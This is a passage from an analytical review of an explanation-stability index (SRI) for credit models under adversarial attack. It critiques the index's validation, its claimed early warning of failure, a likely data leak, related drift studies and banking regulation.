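| Human input | None | Explanations written by experts | None |
| Check against human ratings | None | None | None |

The three indices use similar scales, but a value of 0.68 means something different on each, so nobody can use them to compare a credit model with a medical one. The Explanation Reliability Index partly avoids this problem by keeping separate scores for different kinds of change.

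The experts' texts in LExT are a reference for correctness, but they do not show whether the final score matches anyone's view of which explanations deserve trust. To validate SRI, a lender could ask credit officers to rate how much the reasons changed between the two explanations in each of a sample of pairs, then compare these ratings with the index and with each component. If the cosine alone matched the officers' ratings as well as SRI did, the rank correlation and the judge would add computation without improving the measurement.

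### One number or several

A single number is convenient for ranking cases. A lender with 2,000 attacked applications and time to review only 50 can choose them by sorting on an index, which is simple and reproducible. The OECD also notes that people find an index easier to interpret than a long list of indicators.

However, an index can hide a serious weakness and make it harder to see what needs fixing. Finland came first in the Technology Achievement Index with a rescaled score of 74 out of 100, although it scored only 19 for patents. Similarly, an SRI of 0.70 could come from three scores of 0.70, or from two scores of 0.95 and one of 0.20. In the first case, the explanations have drifted moderately by every measure. In the second, someone should read the two sentences and find out why the judge's score differs from the SHAP comparisons.

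Separate alerts for each component would catch the second case but would also produce more false alarms. If each of three components independently gave a false alarm for 5% of applications, about 14% of applications would trigger at least one. The real figure would probably be lower because the components of SRI overlap. A lender could measure it on applications whose explanations credit officers consider unchanged.

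Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, show how to publish an index without overstating it. Their system uses a language model to score whether a text complies with a collection of Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal documents. They tested it on 15 short texts and combined four results, with weights chosen in advance:

| Component | Weight | Score | Contribution |
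|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for detecting violations | 0.40 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Stability over repeated runs | 0.25 | 0.849 | 0.212 |
| Relevance of retrieved passages | 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Scores within the expected range | 0.15 | 1.000 | 0.150 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.962 |

They call the total a convenience for comparing runs and "not a validated measure", and they report the components next to it, so readers can see how little some of the perfect scores prove. A retrieved passage counted as relevant if it contained any word from a list that included terms as general as "law", which occur in most legal passages. The researchers also set the expected ranges themselves. If F1 had been only 0.5, the total would still have been 0.76 because of these easy components.

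A lender could use SRI in the same way, sorting applications by the index but showing the reviewer the cosine, the rank correlation, the judge's score and both explanations. Quarantining the whole model, as Baviskar's lowest alert level requires, is a bigger step than sorting applications, so the lender should first find out which component caused the low value and whether another reasonable formula would also put the model below the limit.

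## Whether explanation drift warns of failure before accuracy falls

The alert levels of the Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) can serve as warnings only if the index falls before a credit model's predictions fail. Baviskar argues in both papers that it does:

- An attack changes a model's reasons before it changes the predictions.
- SRI detects the change in the reasons.
- The model's performance falls later.
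- The lender has time to act in between.

An early warning from explanation drift would be valuable because performance figures arrive late. In *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) point out that lenders learn whether loans were repaid only months or years after granting them. The Semantic Robustness Index (SRI) can be calculated without waiting for repayment data.

### The source cited for the claim

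Baviskar cites *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) for the claim that explanations change before accuracy falls, but the paper is about a different subject. It shows that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, all work by removing features from a model and measuring the effect. Its experiments compare explanations of models that predict income, recognise handwritten digits and classify breast tumours. None of the experiments involves attacking a model or following one over time, so they cannot test the claim.

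They explained the predictions of an income model, built with LightGBM like Baviskar's credit models, in 30 ways. Methods that replaced removed features with fixed typical values gave very different explanations from methods that drew replacements from real data. A lender that changed its SHAP settings could therefore see large drift even though nobody had attacked the model.

### Two falls that cannot be compared

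The second paper's formal test of early warning requires SRI to be lower in stress periods than in calm ones, by more than the fall in AUROC. SRI was 24.4% lower, while AUROC fell by 8.77%. Baviskar takes this as a sign that attacks disrupt a model's reasoning before its predictions.

The test compares the sizes of two falls, which says nothing about their order. The percentages also answer different questions. The 24.4% is the difference between calm and stress periods, with both models under attack. The 8.77% is the difference between clean and attacked applications within the stress period. The published results allow like-for-like comparisons:

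| Comparison | Change in SRI | Change in AUROC | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to attacked, calm | −10% | −4.5% | −40.5% |
| Clean to attacked, stress | −32% | −8.8% | −38.3% |
| Calm to stress, both attacked | −24.4% | −4.5% | +3.6% |

The first two rows assume that SRI would be 1 without an attack. SRI fell more than AUROC did in every comparison, but the attack reduced accuracy by more than it reduced SRI. If the formal test used accuracy instead of AUROC, SRI would fail it.

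The clearest counterexample is the calm period, when the attack cut accuracy from 0.9985 to 0.5940, well below the 0.826 that a lender would get by predicting that nobody defaults. SRI stayed at 0.90, above every alert level. It was also higher than under stress, even though accuracy fell slightly more in the calm period.

AUROC remained at 0.9554 in the calm period because it measures only how well a model ranks applicants. If an attack raises almost everyone's predicted risk, it can push many good applicants past the cutoff for refusal without changing the ranking much. Consistent with this, Baviskar's figures for expected loss, which use the predicted risks, rose from $157 to $491 per loan in the same period.

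That makes the high SRI puzzling. A loan's SHAP values add up to the difference between its predicted risk and the average prediction. When an attack moves a good loan from a very low predicted risk to a high one, that sum should change from negative to positive. The average cosine could stay at 0.92 only if large positive and negative SHAP values nearly cancelled out in many cases. Baviskar doesn't publish the SHAP values for individual loans that would show whether this happened.

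Baviskar also used only one attack strength in the second paper, so the results can't show whether one measure falls before another. The attack takes ten computational steps, but the lender would see only the finished application.

The first paper did vary the strength of the attack, on a different credit dataset, but reports only AUROC for each level:

| Attack strength | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.735 |
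| 0.01 | about 0.712 |
| 0.05 | 0.658 |
| 0.10 | about 0.56 |

Baviskar reports that SRI often fell before "major AUROC drops" but gives no figures. SRI values at the same attack levels would have shown which measure fell at the weaker attack. AUROC had already dropped at 0.01, the weakest attack tested, so any earlier drop in SRI would have had to occur below that level.

### A credit model that is almost never wrong

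Before the attack, both Lending Club models had an AUROC of 1.0000. They misclassified 3 of 2,000 loans in the calm period and 6 of 2,000 under stress. Credit models are rarely this accurate. The AUROC was 0.735 for the model in Baviskar's first paper and 0.783 for the German random forest.

Baviskar attributes the perfect score to highly separable features. More likely, the data contained information recorded after the outcome. Liashkov and colleagues warn that many public credit datasets include such information, for example the amount recovered after a default. Models trained on it achieve results that no lender could match when deciding on an application.

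Lending Club data has a well-known column of this kind, the total amount a borrower has paid. A borrower who took out $10,000 and paid back $11,500 has probably repaid the loan, while one who paid back only $3,000 probably has not. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that accuracy can reach the high 90% range with this column, and that the task looks difficult without it. *The Challenger* (2025) and *P2P Loan acceptance and default prediction with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also exclude information available only after a loan is issued.

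Baviskar does not list the features, so a leak can only be inferred. A simple check would be to retrain the models without any column recorded after the loan was issued. If AUROC fell to a level more typical of credit models, the original score was probably due to a leak.

A leak would undermine the SRI results as well as the baseline. The attack might have altered payments on loans that did not yet exist at the time of a real application, so SRI would measure the stability of explanations that no applicant could receive. Baviskar also takes the equal scores in calm and stress periods as evidence that the two prediction tasks were equally hard. A leak would make both tasks trivially easy and hide any real difference in difficulty.

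Another result looks wrong. One of Baviskar's cutoffs is meant to flag the riskiest 10% of loans. Since 17.4% of the calm loans defaulted, such a cutoff must miss at least 42% of the defaults, but the paper reports that the cutoff missed 2.9% of them. This is possible only if many loans had the same predicted risk at the cutoff, or if the cutoff did not work as described.

### Drift without failure, and failure with the same drift

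Baviskar's attack also relies on the estimated effects of tiny changes, which are a poor guide to how a tree model behaves. The July 2026 cybersecurity study by Rajhans and Khawarey shows how this can affect a comparison of explanations and predictions.

Besides the phishing data, they attacked XGBoost models on three datasets of network traffic. Their robustness score is the model's accuracy averaged over ten attack strengths, from no attack to the maximum. Their stability score is

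stability = 1 − average of (drift at each strength / drift at maximum strength)

Drift is the average change in the SHAP values. If it grows in proportion to the strength of the attack, stability is 0.5. If it reaches its full size at the weakest attack and stays there, stability is about 0.06. A low score therefore means that the drift came early, as an early warning requires, but not that the drift was large.

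The table compares an attack that estimates effects from tiny changes with one that searches at random:

| Dataset | Robustness, tiny changes | Stability, tiny changes | Robustness, random search | Stability, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.980 | 0.111 | 0.362 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.886 | 0.068 | 0.299 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.973 | 0.159 | 0.460 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.997 | 0.056 | 0.438 | 0.176 |

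Under the attack based on tiny changes, explanations drifted early on all four datasets, but predictions hardly got worse on three of them. On those three, an alarm based on the drift would have warned of a failure that did not occur within the tested range. Giving the attack ten times as many steps on the phishing data did not make it more effective.

Random search made accuracy collapse on all four datasets. On the phishing data, however, the stability score was 0.117, almost the same as before (0.111), when the model had kept working. On two other datasets, the explanations were more stable under the attack that did more damage.

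These results come from single runs, and the stability score leaves out the absolute size of the drift, which might distinguish the attacks better. Still, the results do not support using early drift to predict failure, though they do support measuring drift for its own sake. Rajhans and Khawarey point out that a security analyst may investigate the wrong features even when the model's alert is correct. A refused loan applicant could likewise receive the wrong reasons for a decision that the attack did not change.

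### An experiment that measured lead time

Szandala and Raczkowski (October 2026) tested in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* whether a model's explanations change before it fails. They note that earlier research on monitoring explanations examined whether explanations change, but not whether they change before the model fails.

Their models classified graphs (points joined by connections). Each model stayed fixed while the data changed step by step. For each graph, it gave a set of possible labels that should contain the right one at least 90% of the time. A model counted as failing when that rate fell below 90%. The *lead* is the number of steps between the alarm and the failure.

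Szandala and Raczkowski expected explanations to drift before accuracy fell only if the model had another pattern to rely on. Suppose a model can recognise a graph by either of two patterns. If one gradually disappears, the explanation shifts to the other while the predictions remain correct. The predictions fail only when the second pattern disappears too.

They recorded their predictions in advance and ran each kind of change 30 times. The table gives the results for their main measure, which tracks how much importance the explanation still assigns to the original connections:

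| Change to the data | Expected | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Main pattern gradually thins out | Warning | 9 |
| Main pattern's points gradually disappear | Warning | 13 |
| The same, with irrelevant points added | Warning | 8 |
| Main pattern's connections move to new points | Warning | −14 |
| Both patterns collapse at once | No lead | −1 |
| Harmless change | No alarm | No alarm |
| Background connections become denser | Failure without alarm | No alarm |

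The lead of −14 means the alarm came well after the failure. Another measure, which tracks how importance is distributed, did give a warning in that case, but the researchers added it after seeing the result. In the last row, the model failed in all 30 runs and the main measure never raised an alarm.

As expected, explanation drift gave earlier warning in models that could fall back on something other than the main pattern. To test for a fallback, the researchers deleted the main pattern before the data changed and measured how accurate each model remained. Eighteen of the 30 models stayed above a threshold set in advance. When the main pattern's points later disappeared from the data, drift preceded the fall in accuracy by a median of 29 steps in these models. In the models below the threshold, drift followed the fall by a median of 3.5 steps.

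Simpler monitors did at least as well in some respects. When each monitor was set to give no false alarms on harmless changes, one that tracked only the number of connections per point had a median lead of 8 steps, compared with 3 for the explanations. It also detected the denser background. On real transaction networks, however, the main explanation measure was the only one tested that gave no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. It detected artificially added gradual drift a median of 27 steps before failure. None of the monitors gave advance warning of a real, abrupt market shutdown.

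These results make early warning plausible when data changes gradually. A credit model might be able to judge an applicant by either income or bank balance, and its explanations could show that the income data was deteriorating while its predictions were still good. But an attack that changes many features at once to spoil a prediction looks more like the sudden collapse, where explanation drift gave no advance warning.

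### A fair test for credit models

A fair test of SRI would start with a credit model trained only on information available at the time of application. The tester would define failure in advance, for instance as a fall of 0.05 in AUROC, then attack the model at many strengths, using a method that works on tree models, and calculate SRI, AUROC and accuracy at each one. If SRI dropped below 0.75 at a strength of 0.02 but AUROC did not fall by 0.05 until the strength reached 0.04, the explanations would be more sensitive to the attack than the predictions.

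The greater sensitivity of explanations gives a lender time to respond only if attackers strengthen their attacks gradually. Some fraudsters may probe a credit model with small changes, but others could start with an attack they have already perfected. The test would also need to include harmless changes of similar size, because a useful monitor should not raise an alarm when predictions are not at risk.

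Measuring actual lead time requires dated applications. SRI is hard to use on these because it compares the same application before and after an attack, and a lender that receives a manipulated application doesn't have the honest version. The lender could attack a fresh sample of applications itself every month, but that would test the model's vulnerability without detecting attacks by others. It could also compare this month's typical explanations with those from an earlier period, but that would be a different index.

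Whichever signal the lender chooses, it should keep the credit model and the judge fixed, record the signal each month and wait for the loan outcomes. Liashkov and colleagues warn that simply splitting the data by date can include outcomes that nobody would have known at the time. Their public data for testing models with delayed outcomes has no calendar dates, so it could not show whether a warning came before a particular economic downturn.

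Because of the delay, an alarm's lead time can be measured against either the start of the failure or the arrival of the data that reveals it. Suppose a model starts to fail on loans granted in June, a monitor raises an alarm in August, and repayment data reveals the problem the following June. The alarm came ten months before the repayment data, which could save the lender a good deal of money, but two months after the failure began, so it did not predict the failure. A study should report both figures.

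Every monitor in the comparison should have the same false alarm rate. Even at a rate of 5% per month, about 46% of years without any problem would contain at least one false alarm, if the months are independent. *FMMO* (2026) proposes raising an alert when any one of several methods, including explanation stability, detects a problem. This rule adds false alarms, as separate alerts for SRI's components would, and it does not show which method gave the earliest useful warning.

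The simplest alternative to SRI is to monitor the average predicted risk, which requires neither SHAP values nor a judge. Baviskar's expected loss figures suggest that this average would have risen sharply in the calm period, when SRI gave no alert. That comparison favours the simple monitor because Baviskar attacked every test application. If only 1% of applications were manipulated, the same attack would raise the average expected loss by about 2%, which a lender could easily miss. SRI would have to outperform such monitors at realistic attack rates, and the full index would also have to outperform its SHAP comparisons alone.

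### What regulators ask for

Both papers present SRI as a response to regulatory expectations and cite SR 11-7, US guidance from 2011 on managing the risks of models used by banks. That guidance was still in force when Baviskar wrote, but US banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *SR 26-2* (2026). The regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

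The new risk-based guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A large bank's LightGBM credit model would therefore fall under it, but a language model that judges the explanations apparently would not.

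The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems such as credit scoring models to be accurate, robust and open to effective human oversight. Robustness includes resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. A lender therefore has good reason to test its credit model against such inputs, but the Act does not prescribe an index of explanation stability.
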